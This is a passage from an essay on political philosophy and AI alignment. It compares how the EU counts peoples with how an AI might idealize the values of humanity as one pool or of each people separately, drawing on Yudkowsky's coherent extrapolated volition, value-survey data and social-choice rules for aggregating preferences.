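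Nicolaïdis doubts that a precise test of what counts as a people is desirable. She warns against reifying national peoples by treating them as the only natural units whose interests a union may count. She points out that a state may contain several peoples, and that some of these may not be national. She would rather "live with the under-defined". This is reasonable in a theory that describes an open-ended process, but a voting rule needs a definite number of voters.

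### Scotland and Catalonia

Scotland has its own parliament, courts and schools, and most of its voters have often backed the losing side in British elections. In 2014 the British government allowed a referendum on independence, and 55 per cent voted to stay in the United Kingdom. Residents aged 16 or over could vote, including citizens of other EU countries, but about 700,000 people born in Scotland and living in England could not. For the referendum, the Scottish people were those who lived in Scotland, wherever they came from. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not hold another such vote without Westminster's consent.

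Spain never agreed to a vote on Catalan independence. Its constitution recognises "nationalities" within the country but is based on the indissoluble unity of the Spanish nation, and its Constitutional Court suspended the referendum that the Catalan government had called for 1 October 2017. Police used force to try to stop the vote. About 90 per cent of those who voted chose independence, but only about 43 per cent of the electorate took part, and most opponents stayed away, so the result is weak evidence of what Catalans as a whole wanted. The vote also could not settle the underlying dispute, because the Spanish government held that the decision belonged to all Spaniards.

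The Union has mostly sided with its member states. In 2004 the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, said that a territory that left a member state would also leave the Union. McEwen, in *Towards a More Effective EU Response to Domestic Sovereignty Conflicts*, notes that the EU has actively supported nations emerging from sovereignty conflicts in its neighbourhood, but calls such conflicts within its member states internal matters. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union supports this position by requiring respect for each state's territorial integrity, though McEwen thinks the position overlooks many other parts of the treaties. *Democracy in Question*, which compares the Scottish and Catalan votes with the Greek referendum of 2015, is more critical, concluding that the EU's narrow idea of national identity leaves no meaningful room for several peoples below the level of the state.

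A demoicrat can defend the Union's caution, because a centre that could recognise new peoples against the will of their states would have great power over every member. But the same norm of non-domination should also protect Catalans from Spain. Belgium shows that a state can give the peoples within it a say without the Union having to recognise them, though this adds another veto. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, refused to approve the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The Belgian government needed the region's consent to sign, so Wallonia held up the agreement for about two weeks until it obtained assurances.

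### Minorities without a territory of their own

Scotland and Catalonia at least have clear boundaries. About a million Hungarians live in Romania, more than the whole population of Luxembourg, but many live in mixed towns. They have a state that speaks their language next door, but it cannot vote for them without interfering in Romania. Other groups fit the criteria even less neatly:

| Group | Own state? | Own elected institutions? | Shared language? |
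|---|---|---|---|
| Austrians | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the same as the Germans' |
| Catalans | No | Yes | Yes, alongside Spanish |
| Sámi | No | Yes, with limited powers | Several related languages |
| Roma | No | In a few countries, such as Hungary | Many speak forms of Romani, many do not |

The Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, have separate elected parliaments in the first three countries. A union that recognised them as one people would have to count votes across four states, two of them outside the EU. Several million Roma live in the EU, spread across nearly every member state. They come closest to Nicolaïdis's idea of a people that no territory defines, but no institution could ratify a treaty on behalf of all of them.

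### People who move, and people of several peoples or none

About 14 million EU citizens live in a member state other than their own. As Bellamy notes, they can vote there in local and European elections, but not in national ones. They therefore do not help choose the minister who represents that country in the Council, but they add to the minister's voting weight, because the population figures for the Council's double majority count residents. This matters most in Luxembourg, where nearly half the residents are foreigners, most of them from other EU countries. In a 2015 referendum there, 78 per cent of voters rejected letting long-term foreign residents vote in national elections.

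Bellamy's conditions favour the residents, since someone who has worked and paid taxes in Luxembourg for twenty years has much the same stake in its decisions as a citizen. His remedy is naturalisation, in which states should not discriminate among applicants who are prepared to accept the duties of citizenship. This helps people who want to move from one people to another more than it helps those who feel they belong to two. A person with two citizenships can already vote for two governments, and so has some influence on two votes in the Council. Voting twice in European elections is illegal, as Giovanni di Lorenzo, the editor of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, discovered in 2014. He holds German and Italian passports and said on television that he had voted with both.

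Others have no vote at all. When Latvia regained its independence in 1991, it restored citizenship to those who had held it before the Soviet occupation and to their descendants, but people who had settled there in Soviet times had to apply. More than 150,000 residents, mostly Russian speakers, are still "non-citizens". They cannot vote even in local or European elections, yet Latvia's population figure includes them. Nicolaïdis asks whether demoicracy should make room for people who identify with several peoples or with none. A union that represents peoples through their states can make room for such people only if it also represents individuals directly, and even then Latvia's non-citizens would be left out because they cannot vote.

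### How far do nations differ in their values?

These cases concern who should have a say. An AI that learned what different peoples value would also need to know whether members of one people hold similar values. Survey researchers study this by splitting the variation in people's answers into differences between national averages and differences among people within each country.

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, a psychologist who compared IBM employees in many countries. His scales measure, for example, how readily people accept unequal power and whether they put the individual before the group. About 80 per cent of the variation on these scales lay within countries, and an earlier estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. Hofstede had reported that nationality explained only 4.2 per cent of the variation in answers to his questions. That figure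 may be so low partly because single answers are noisy.

How much people's answers differ between countries, rather than within them, depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, used the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which put the same questions to 87,882 people in 59 countries. For each of 243 questions, they calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between countries divided by the total variance. A value of zero means that knowing someone's country does not help predict their answer, and a value of one means that everyone in the same country gives the same answer. On average, country accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in answers about sexuality, 26 per cent for religion, 17 per cent for migration, 13 per cent for economic values and 9 per cent for science and technology.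 Its share was below half for every question. The pattern was similar when they grouped people by town, region or broad cultural zone instead.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three international surveys and also found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values looked like something the members of a nation share. People in different countries also seem to understand values in similar ways. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found that the examples participants gave of a value mostly varied more within countries than between them, and that people in other countries could usually tell which value an example stood for.

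Nationality predicts little about an individual's values. Suppose a value has a total variance of 1, with 0.2 between countries and 0.8 within them. The expected squared difference between two people is then 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 if they are compatriots, and 2 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 2 if they come from different countries. Taking square roots, we find that people from different countries differ by only about 12 per cent more than compatriots do. For views on sexuality, where country accounts for 31 per cent of the variance, they differ by about 20 per cent more.

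Even so, small differences in averages can reverse a majority. If 60 per cent of one people and 40 per cent of another of equal size support a proposal, the two peoples would vote opposite ways, though only 4 per cent of the variation in support lies between them. In the most recent surveys used in Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. If the two countries count equally, nationality explains only about 11 per cent of the variation in these answers. A system that ignored nationality for that reason would miss how differently the two peoples value obedience.

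Jackson and Medvedev followed 40 questions about values across 76 countries from 1981 to 2022 and found that national averages had moved apart on 27 of them, most of all on tolerance of homosexuality, though the pace has slowed. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend. They also found that countries whose citizens disagree more, such as India and South Africa, tend to have averages closer to those of the rest of the world. An AI that took each nation's average as its values would therefore describe India as fairly typical and miss the large differences among Indians.

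Country could still be the best single grouping available. Taras and colleagues suggest that professions, social classes, and free and oppressed societies may have more distinct cultures than countries do. However, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of how language models imitate survey answers, compared the real answers of pairs of groups that differed in country, gender, age, education or income. Pairs from different countries differed more than pairs with different levels of education in roughly 82 per cent of comparisons, and more than pairs of different gender in about 92 per cent. This is consistent with most variation lying within countries, since gender or schooling alone separates people even less than nationality does. The finding on education fits less well with the suggestion about class, though the studies measured different values and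 the 2026 study did not test professions.

All these surveys record what people say now, in reply to questions that researchers chose. Reflection might bring peoples closer together or move them further apart, and the surveys cannot show which.

### The incentive to split

Groups also have reasons unrelated to their values for claiming to be peoples, such as gaining votes. Suppose three peoples with 5, 4 and 3 million members share a river. The largest wants a dam and the other two do not. If each people has one vote, the largest loses by two to one. If it splits into two peoples that both still want the dam, the vote is tied, and if it splits into three, it wins by three to two. If each person has one vote instead, the dam's supporters have 5 million of the 12 million votes however they divide themselves, and they lose.

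Compromises between the two rules reduce the reward without removing it. Under Penrose's square-root rule, a people of 4 million that splits in half gains about 41 per cent:

| Rule | Weight of one people of 4 million | Combined weight of two peoples of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per people | 1 | 2 |
| Square root of population | 2,000 | 2,828 |
| Heads | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

If peoples are never to gain by splitting or merging, the weights of the parts must always add up to the weight of the whole. Only weights proportional to population meet this condition. Any rule that protects small peoples by giving them extra weight therefore rewards splitting, and a union that uses such a rule needs some control over its list of members.

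The EU's double majority has the same weakness. If Germany's 16 *Länder* joined as separate members, the Union would have 42 members and a law would need 24 of them. With three partners, even Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus, the *Länder* could then block any law. Germany and those three cannot do this today because together they have less than a fifth of the Union's population. The treaties prevent such a split by requiring every existing member to approve a new one. Under unanimity, a people that already has a veto gains much less from a second one, but a minority without a veto gains a great deal by becoming a member.

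Governments have acted on this incentive. In 1944 the Soviet Union asked for a seat in the future United Nations for each of its 16 republics, and eventually got extra seats for Ukraine and Belarus. In 1889 the United States admitted the Dakota Territory as two states, which gave its roughly half a million inhabitants four senators instead of two. Republicans, who expected to win both states, had favoured the division.

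Splitting a real state is disruptive, though, and most people who want independence want more than votes. The mere threat of secession can be useful. According to openDemocracy's *Democratized secession in Scotland and Catalonia*, the Scottish National Party could press the rest of the United Kingdom on matters such as EU membership by threatening another referendum. Brexit shows the limits of such threats, since Britain left the EU although most Scottish voters had chosen to stay.

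### A list for a union and a list for an AI

In a political union, the best criterion for counting as a people is having institutions of self-government. Someone must cast a people's vote, answer to its members for it, apply the common laws at home and, if the people decides to leave, negotiate its exit. A shared culture cannot do any of this. By this criterion, Scotland and Catalonia would be candidates, so the union also needs a rule about who may recognise a new member. The EU's rule of unanimity is harsh on stateless nations, but it makes it almost impossible for a member to split itself up to gain votes. The system would be fairer if states also gave the peoples within them a say in what their ministers do in Brussels, as Belgium does.

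An AI that drew on peoples as sources of values would need groups whose members share something that would be lost if it pooled their values with everyone else's. Language, culture and mutual trust are better guides to such groups than statehood, so the AI could include the Roma and the Sámi without a government that represents them all. The surveys suggest that the useful groups also depend on the question. Nations or cultural zones may be reasonable sources on religion and sexuality, but they are much less informative on science or the economy. The AI could also count one person as a member of several peoples, for instance by dividing her weight between them, which is harder to do with a seat in the Council.

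The looser criterion makes the incentive to split much stronger. Founding a state takes territory, taxes and recognition by other states, but a group could claim a separate culture with almost no effort if that gave it more influence over the AI. The designers could remove the incentive by weighting every source by its number of members. The list would then affect how the AI learned people's values but not how much each person counted, and small peoples would lose the protection separate sources might have given them. If the designers gave small peoples extra weight instead, somebody would have to decide which groups qualify. In the EU the existing members decide this together, but for an AI the decision could easily fall to the company that builds it.

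## Should an AI idealize the values of humanity as one, or of each people separately?

A company could avoid drawing up a list of peoples by treating humanity as a single source of values. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took this approach in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the best-known proposal for an AI that acts on idealized values. He asked what goal builders should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if they could make it pursue any goal they liked. He answered that it should begin from what humankind would want under better conditions than the real ones.

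### What the AI would idealize

Yudkowsky distinguishes what people want from what they decide. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes, one of which holds it. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him.

Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. An AI extrapolating Fred's volition would leave out the murder, because a Fred who hated less would reject it.

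Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate what people would be like if they had "grown up farther together", rather than if each had made every decision alone in a padded cell. People change through company and argument, and he thought some of these influences make them kinder. The AI would therefore have to estimate how people would affect one another as well as how each would change alone.

It would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is why he calls the volition coherent. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. It should also take more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. If the wishes do not cohere, the AI must not force them to, even if it has to conclude that humanity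 wants nothing in particular.

While writing the essay, Yudkowsky came to see the extrapolation mainly as a starting procedure that would ask idealized versions of people what should replace it. He then worried that strict rules about agreement would make it too hard to replace, and suggested that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the procedure without compromise. Demoicrats would recognise this as a question of constituent power, the power to set the basic rules.

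Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website about mathematics and AI safety, gives a simpler version of the idea. The AI would do whatever most living humans would predictably want in common if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. For example, it would stop another AI from turning people into paperclips, since nearly everyone would want it to, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would probably still disagree about them. The account recommends saving this goal for a later AI because the goal is far too complicated for the first attempt.

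### Why every living person?

Yudkowsky would include everyone partly because programmers have no better claim than other people to decide the future. He imagines members of al-Qaeda who are clever enough to build a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they could hope to persuade him only of general advice that they would also have to follow, such as allowing for one's own errors and including the whole world. Both sides can accept this procedure while each hopes it will prove them right. Including everyone also gives people less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

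According to Arbital, living humans are a Schelling point for the extrapolation base, the set of people whose values the AI idealizes. A Schelling point is a choice that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Animals and the dead are not in the base, but the AI would take their wishes into account if the living would want that on reflection. Young children and uncontacted tribes can neither help nor hinder the project, but they are in the base because the project will shape their future.

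Yudkowsky also considered an AI that would serve each person's volition separately. He rejected this as a starting point because nobody could reverse it. Under a collective procedure, decisions could still pass to individuals if people wanted that, but once the programmers had fixed how individuals interact, there would be no common procedure for changing those rules. The programmers would have to get everything right on the first attempt, including who counts as an individual. He doubted, for example, that an AI should follow an infant's volition wherever it led.

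### One value system or several

Let *P* stand for all living people and *E* for the process of idealizing a group's values and keeping those that cohere. A single base produces one value system:

*V* = *E*(*P*)

With separate bases, the designers first divide *P* into peoples *P*₁ to *P*ₙ and idealize each one:

*V*₁ = *E*(*P*₁), …, *V*ₙ = *E*(*P*ₙ)

Each people's value system then guides what the AI does for that people. On shared matters, where one answer binds or affects several peoples, the AI also needs a rule *R* that turns their value systems into a joint decision: *D* = *R*(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ).

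Suppose an AI acts on any wish that at least 90 per cent of a base share. After idealization, 95 per cent of people A think doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients to die, and 95 per cent of people B think they should not. The result depends on the size of A:

| Members of A and B | Share of both in favour | Single base | Separate bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million and 10 million | 77% | No agreement, so the AI does nothing | In favour for A, against for B |
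| 200 million and 10 million | 91% | In favour for everyone | In favour for A, against for B |

B's members are equally united in both cases, but in the second, a single base makes their opposition a small exception to a general agreement. The 90 per cent threshold is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky gives no figure. Under his rule, B could still prevail if its members cared much more than A's.

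### Three points at which peoples can merge

Peoples can merge when the designers choose whose values to idealize, while the AI idealizes them, or when it combines the results, so the choice between a single base and separate ones is less simple than the notation suggests. Nicolaïdis and other demoicrats developed their norms for political unions, but the norms can be applied at each of these stages.

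For a single base, the designers put everyone into one pool, where a Maltese woman is one of about eight billion people and Malta does not count separately. For separate bases, they enter each person as a member of a people. A demoicratic design would do both, since peoples take part in a demoicracy as states and as citizens. The Danish organic farmer who opposed her government over pesticides would count once among the Danes and once in a common pool, where her wishes could add to those of Austrian farmers.

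A demoicrat would also object to a safeguard that Arbital proposes in case most of humanity turns out to be cruel. The AI would idealize the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and let them accept or reject what everyone else wants. If they reject it, the AI would try again without those who would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI would shut down. The contributors could not rewrite the outcome, and the AI would idealize everyone else as though the check did not exist, so that nobody's wishes would be adjusted to please the contributors. But most contributors would probably come from a few rich countries, so a few peoples would hold a veto that the others lack.

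Even if an AI starts from each people's values separately, the peoples can still merge as it idealizes them. In Yudkowsky's version, people grow up farther together with all of humankind, so the AI has to imagine a worldwide public that doesn't exist, whose members argue until they have influenced one another. This resembles the federalist hope that Europeans would become a single people, except that the merging would happen in the AI's prediction. If the predicted Maltese ended up agreeing with everyone else, it would be hard to tell whether good arguments had persuaded them or they had simply been outnumbered.

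Idealizing each people in isolation would be no better than idealizing each person alone. Danes read foreign books, marry foreigners and copy their neighbours' policies, and Nicolaïdis wants peoples to take an interest in one another's politics. A demoicratic design would let each people hear the others' arguments but decide its response in its own public debate. The designers could also vary the amount of contact between peoples and rely most on the values that come out the same each time. Yudkowsky allows a small search of this kind but warns against trying many procedures until one gives a result the programmers like.

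At the last point, the AI combines the results. With a single base, it looks for agreement among all persons, while with separate bases it looks for agreement within each people and applies *R* only to shared matters. A demoicratic design would combine as little as possible. Each people would keep its own answer on assisted dying, for example, and accept that its neighbour's answer is valid there, much as Germany had to accept that French liqueur was properly made. Choosing *R* is a separate problem.

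### Would idealized values converge?

The strongest criticism of a single base is that peoples will not all reach the same values on reflection. If they did, *V*₁ to *V*ₙ would all equal *V*, and it would make little difference where the peoples merged. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the view that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI should help it discover. They see coherent extrapolated volition as perhaps the purest expression of that view, because it attributes moral disagreement to ignorance, lack of time or impulses that people's better selves would reject.

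Leibo and colleagues draw on the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, who contrasts the "thick" morality of a particular culture with a "thin" one that all cultures might accept. People do not experience their own morality as a universal core with local additions, and breaking a local rule can feel just as wrong as breaking a universal one. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be thin. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies work because courts, legislatures and shared norms let people live together without agreeing on their goals. Demoicrats similarly deny that a union needs a single people.

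Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the assumption that people would come to agree on values if they had enough education, information and time to think. They call it the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. In their view, people would still disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, though they concede that better information and discussion could settle some other disputes.

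The best available evidence for convergence comes from real people, who have never had unlimited time and information, so it cannot show what idealized people would think.

Part of the criticism also misreads Yudkowsky's essay. Leibo and colleagues retell its al-Qaeda story as one in which the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. In the essay they agree only on a procedure, and the al-Qaeda programmers still hope it will favour Islam. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that one grand theory of morality would be right for everyone. People can disagree forever without refuting his proposal, because the AI would act only on whatever agreement exists.

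The proposal would be useless without some agreement, however, and Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect agreement. Israelis and Palestinians, or Indians and Pakistanis, may hate each other, but their hatreds point in opposite directions and cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This argument works better for hatred than for attachment. Israelis and Palestinians who no longer hated each other might both still want Jerusalem as their capital.

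Several works from 2026 restate the doubts about convergence. *Against Coercion* (2026) notes that there is no list of values that even moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists would all accept, though this does not prove that no true values exist. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and denies that humanity has any coherent common goal. It relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, which shows that no rule can always turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as having no dictator.

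The theorem does not apply well to Yudkowsky's proposal, because the AI would consider how strongly people want things and could leave options unranked. It also does not favour idealizing each people's values separately, since combining rankings is as difficult within France as across the world.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish without imposing any one idealized picture of a good life. They propose many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. This is not independent support for Leibo's argument, because Krier also helped write Leibo's 2025 paper and the two papers share four design principles. Their approach also differs from demoicracy, which gives peoples a special standing, because it lets individual users and communities of many kinds choose what an AI should promote.

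### The case for separate bases

If nobody knows whether the peoples' idealized values converge, idealizing each people's values separately looks like the cautious choice. It preserves any differences that idealizing them together might override. If the values do converge, separate idealization will reach much the same results with some extra computing.

Separate bases also protect small peoples from domination. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity formed one coherent group, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He declined to prevent this with a built-in list of rights, because he thought programmers who imposed their own list would be taking over the world. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a trusted person who could review the outcome and stop it. On Pettit's account, the 20 per cent would already be dominated, because they would depend on the goodwill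 of the others and of one judge. With separate bases, a suitable rule for shared matters could give a small people protection that did not depend on anyone's goodwill.

Peoples have also already bargained over how to share power, as the EU's voting rules and Denmark's exemptions show. A single base with equal weights for each person would replace these arrangements with a rule that no people had negotiated, and Malta's whole population would have about 0.007 per cent of the weight. A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that, if the aim is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence to have no reason to defect. The comment concerns individuals such as researchers and investors, but it applies at least as well to states, which can regulate AI companies or build rival systems.

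This last argument helps powerful peoples as well as small ones. The veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council is also an existing bargain, and it mostly reflects who won the Second World War. An AI that preserved every such bargain would preserve old inequalities, so a demoicrat should want to keep only the bargains that restrain powerful peoples.

### The case for a single base

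The main moral objection to idealizing each people's values separately is that only persons, not peoples, can suffer and hope, so each person should count equally. If peoples counted equally instead, one Maltese citizen would weigh as much as about 2,500 Indians. A demoicrat can reply, as Bellamy does for political unions, that persons control their common life through their peoples. But if persons care about that control on reflection, idealizing humanity's values as one will already include their concern.

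Whether it would prevail there depends on what everyone else wants. In Arbital's example, a small minority feels strongly about protecting animals, and it should get its way because most people would gain little from harming animals. The Sámi could expect an AI with a single base to help preserve their languages, because hardly anyone wants those languages to disappear. Catalans who want independence would be in a weaker position, since other Spaniards outnumber Catalans by about five to one and many of them care strongly about keeping Spain together. Acting only on agreement therefore protects small peoples better when the majority is indifferent than when it opposes them.

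It also protects them only from the AI. If two peoples disagree about a dam and the AI does nothing, the people upstream can still build it. Idealizing each people's values separately would have the same weakness if every people had to agree on shared matters, so both designs need a rule for when peoples can't agree.

Another objection to separate bases is that any list of peoples is partly arbitrary, yet it affects whose wishes prevail. A gay man in a country where most people reject homosexuality would have allies all over the world in a single base, but in a separate one he might have to rely on his compatriots changing their minds as the AI idealized their values. Most disagreement about values also lies within countries, at least before reflection. If that remained true afterwards, many of the separate value systems would give as little guidance on disputed questions as a single one.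 The demoicratic design adds a common pool alongside the separate bases, but this would help the gay man only on matters that the peoples decide together.

Yudkowsky's argument against starting with individuals also applies to peoples. If the programmers fixed the list of peoples and the rule for shared matters, any mistake would be permanent, whereas a single humanity could still choose to divide itself. But this assumes the rules can't be changed. The EU's members can amend their treaties together, and England and Scotland merged by treaty, so separate bases could include a procedure for revising the rules or merging by consent. Under a single base, a small people that wanted its own would need the rest of humanity to agree.

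Each design can therefore develop into the other, and the lasting difference is who must consent to the change. With separate bases, the peoples would have to consent, and if all of them had to agree, one could block a reform that the rest needed. Yudkowsky feared the same kind of deadlock when he wrote that people can hardly get rid of compromise if they must compromise on how to do it. Like demoicrats generally, I would be less willing than he is to let a strong majority rewrite the rules for everyone, but Schütze's double majority of peoples and persons shows that unanimity is not the only alternative.

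### Limits on what idealized wishes may decide

Some critics think that neither a single base nor separate ones should be the final authority. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) first argues against giving each population an AI that reflects its present values. It cites a UNICEF estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and a report that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations. An AI that faithfully represented the majority in such places would have to go along with these practices.

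This is a strong argument against separate bases without idealization, but a weaker one against separate bases with it, because parents who understood the harm might stop hitting their children. But Kazeev and Phan do not trust idealization either. They complain that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", since it treats whatever idealized humanity wants as correct. If idealized people approved of well-meant lies, the AI would lie to them. Kazeev and Phan would instead make competence the AI's objective and require it to be accurate, honest and lawful whatever anyone wanted. Within those limits, it could adapt to different cultures.

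They defend these requirements as means that almost any society needs, though they concede that any defence comes from within some tradition. They define lawfulness as support for predictable rules that bind rulers and citizens alike, so an AI would not have to obey every statute or help enforce a law against homosexuality. Someone would still have to decide which statutes it may disregard.

Demoicrats have reason to accept some common requirements, since the EU admits only democracies and lets a common court hold its members to shared rules. But the member peoples ratified those requirements, whereas Kazeev and Phan would have AI developers adopt the common requirements for AI. Developers would publish each version so that affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it. Yudkowsky predicted that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. A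 right to challenge the requirements would help correct such mistakes, but it would give people much less power than a right to ratify them.

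## How could an AI decide a shared matter from several peoples' values?

An AI that idealized each people's values separately would still need a rule for deciding shared matters. Developers already face smaller versions of this problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent may have to answer to its developer, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance, which better engineering does not remove. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that a system can perform almost perfectly, and transparently, while serving one group it acts for at the expense of another.

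Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful systems to follow "the will of humanity", which they represent as a table with a row for each person. They admit that turning the table into a single decision requires a method for combining the rows, but they do not say which method is right.

Social choice theory studies methods for combining several people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies already combine people's values without saying how. The companies ask people to compare answers from a language model, train a second model to predict the comparisons, and use its scores to train the first. This method assumes that all evaluators share one true set of preferences and differ only by random error. When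 their preferences do differ, the scores blend them in a way that nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues propose having several evaluators rank the answers and using a stated rule to combine the rankings. A stated rule can also fail, but others can examine it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that takes this approach and reports that some current methods provably violate principles for combining preferences fairly.

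### Three peoples and one vaccine

Suppose three peoples face an epidemic and can pool the vaccine they produce. A has 60 million members, B has 30 million and C has 10 million. They must agree how to share the doses. Let *u*ᵢ(*o*) be the value of option *o* to people *i*, averaged over its members, after the AI has idealized their values. The fallback, *d*ᵢ, is what people *i* gets if they agree on nothing. The numbers are invented to show how the rules differ:

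| Option | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: everyone vaccinates the oldest first, and the pool supplies doses accordingly | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Y: doses go first to the places with the most infections | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Z: doses go out by population, with a reserve for outbreaks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fallback: no joint rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A has many old people and prefers X. B has the worst outbreaks and prefers Y. C has few old people and would rather vaccinate its health workers and teachers first, so X would leave it worse off than no agreement would.

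### Adding up the values

The simplest rule multiplies each people's value by a weight *w*ᵢ and picks the option with the highest total:

maximise Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*o*)

If each people is weighted by its share of the population, X scores 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.64. Z scores 0.59 and Y scores 0.46, so the AI chooses X. If each people has a weight of one, Z scores 1.7, Y scores 1.6 and X scores 0.8, so the AI chooses Z.

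The best-known argument for adding the parties' values together comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Greaves sets out the conditions of his theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each party's ranking of the options, including gambles between them, must be consistent in the way expected utility theory describes, and so must the overall ranking. If every party finds one option at least as good as another, the overall ranking must agree, and it must put that option strictly higher if some party strictly prefers it. The overall ranking then matches the one produced by adding up the parties' values, each on a suitable scale. Harsanyi had individuals in mind, but the mathematics works equally well for peoples.

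Harsanyi also anticipated part of Yudkowsky's proposal. In a note to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), he suggested that readers who distrust people's actual preferences could instead use the "true" preferences those people would have with perfect information, logic and care. He thought it should not be too difficult to give these ideal conditions some practical meaning.

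The conditions are hard to reject outright, because if all three peoples preferred Z to Y, a rule that chose Y would help nobody. But adding up the peoples' values does not protect a people that loses. Under population weights, C bears a loss because A gains more, and it would have to bear the next loss for the same reason. Keeping the peoples separate also doesn't change the total under these weights, since multiplying each people's average by its population and adding the results is the same as adding up all the individuals. Unless separate idealization had changed what people want, the AI might as well have used a single pool. The rule's advantage is that it always gives an answer, except in the rare event of a tie.

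### What does a value of 0.6 mean?

Adding the parties' scores assumes that 0.6 for A means the same as 0.6 for B. The theorem does not show this, because expected utility theory fixes a party's values only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) gives the example of two people who both score something 5 but may not mean the same thing by it.

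The scale used for each people's numbers can decide the outcome. If the AI doubled all of B's numbers, B's ranking would stay the same, but equal weights would now choose Y, with 2.6 against 2.3 for Z. Population weights would switch from X to Z, with 0.77 against 0.76 for Y. Under equal weights, doubling B's scale has the same effect as splitting B into two peoples that want the same thing. An AI could make such a mistake unintentionally. Survey researchers know that people in some countries choose the ends of a rating scale more readily than people in others, and a system that learned from their answers might mistake this habit for stronger preferences.

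One remedy is to rescale each people's values so that its best option counts as 1 and its worst as 0. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, discuss this for the related problem of a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to weigh theories with no common unit. In the vaccine example, Z then beats Y by 1.93 to 1.90. But if somebody proposes a fourth option, W, worth −1.0 to A, 0.5 to B and 0 to C, A's range stretches down to W. This shrinks A's preference for Z over Y on the new scale, and Y wins by 2.50 to 2.23, even though W itself comes last. B could therefore get its favourite by proposing something terrible for A.

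Hoang suggests taking the median score, a method called majority judgment. If the AI takes the median of the three peoples, Z wins with 0.6, against 0.4 for Y and 0.3 for X. The median also limits what people can gain by exaggerating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If she claims 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. However, if the AI instead takes the median of all persons, and A's members agree with one another, A decides everything, because it has 60 per cent of the people and its score is always the median.

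Peoples' values can sometimes be compared. A life saved or a year of illness avoided is much the same in A as in C, so vaccines are an easier case than, say, the protection of a sacred site. Harsanyi argued that we should not assume two people differ in their capacity for satisfaction without evidence that they do. This is a sensible default for an AI, and it supports giving every person the same scale. But the peoples in the example also disagree about whether an old person's life should count as much as a teacher's, and counting lives cannot settle that.

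### When peoples expect different futures

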